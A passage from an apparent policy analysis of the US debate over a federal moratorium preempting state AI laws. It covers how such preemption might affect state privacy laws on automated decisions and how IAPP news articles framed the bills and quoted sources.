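Obernolte blamed the states for Congress's inaction. He said state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had therefore resisted a federal privacy law. He argued that Congress needed a moratorium before the same thing happened with AI. The history of the privacy bills partly supports his argument. But a moratorium would also have left companies with few state AI laws to escape, which would have weakened a major reason for them to want a federal law. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the moratorium a ten-year "free pass".

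The states have been mostly right that Congress would not act soon. Congress has not passed general rules for AI, though it did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by June 2026 states were regulating AI more than before Trump's order, though with narrower bills. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing Congress before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

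But federal proposals have changed a great deal. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had argued on opposite sides of the moratorium, but in June 2026 they published a joint draft that would override some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The override would last three years and cover only laws on developing AI models, Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC*. Much of the rest of the draft resembled laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This was probably the bill whose negotiations LaCasse had covered a few days earlier.

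By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, and none would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, though he co-led the original. By leaving stronger state laws in place, the bills come close to the high floor Kemp had asked for, but FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. Democrats, who have opposed overriding state laws without a bipartisan federal law, take control of Congress in January, so a broad moratorium looks unlikely for now. At a panel the week of December 4, a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

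### Would a moratorium disable state privacy laws?

Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's comprehensive privacy law, told the IAPP that the moratorium would probably preempt the law's rules on profiling that leads to legally important decisions, even though those rules never mention artificial intelligence. Companies profile people with anything from simple statistics to neural networks, and he doubted that any court could determine which of those methods count as AI.

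Collin Walke, a lawyer who had led efforts in Oklahoma's legislature to pass a privacy law, disagreed. He said that using the moratorium against so many states' privacy laws would start a big legal fight, and that most companies could already comply with those laws and had no reason to push back. Walke was predicting what companies would do, and he could be right even if the moratorium's text covered the privacy laws.

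Elkins has the better argument on the text. The moratorium named "automated decision systems" separately from AI, so a court might not have needed to decide whether a profiling tool counted as AI. Daniel Pietragallo, a former Colorado assistant attorney general, read it similarly. He told an IAPP conference that the moratorium would have stopped Colorado from acting against companies that ignored residents' requests to opt out of automated profiling, though the state might still have sued some of them for unfair or deceptive practices. But rights such as seeing or deleting personal data don't depend on automated decisions, so the moratorium would probably have left most of a typical privacy law in force.

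Because of the Senate vote, no court had to settle the matter. Trump's order raised it again because California's privacy law also covers automated decisions. Duball wrote in November 2025 that states with such laws would have to wait and see. The Obernolte-Trahan draft largely avoided the problem by limiting preemption to laws on model development.

### What the coverage puts first

Nearly all of the 13 IAPP news articles on these bills and the order begin with a step in the lawmaking process, such as a vote, a veto or a leaked draft. They then explain what the measure would require and present reactions. Together, the 13 articles quote about 20 public officials, about ten lawyers, and roughly half a dozen people each from advocacy groups and business.

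Duball's June article on the moratorium leans toward the states, even though the IAPP has many corporate readers. It quotes five people who defend state action or warn of what the states would lose, and only one, Rossen, who favors limiting state action. Andrews's article on the House vote is more balanced, largely because she covered a hearing where both parties spoke. None of the 13 articles gives a figure for what it costs a company to follow differing state AI laws, or quotes anyone whom an automated system turned down for a job or a loan.
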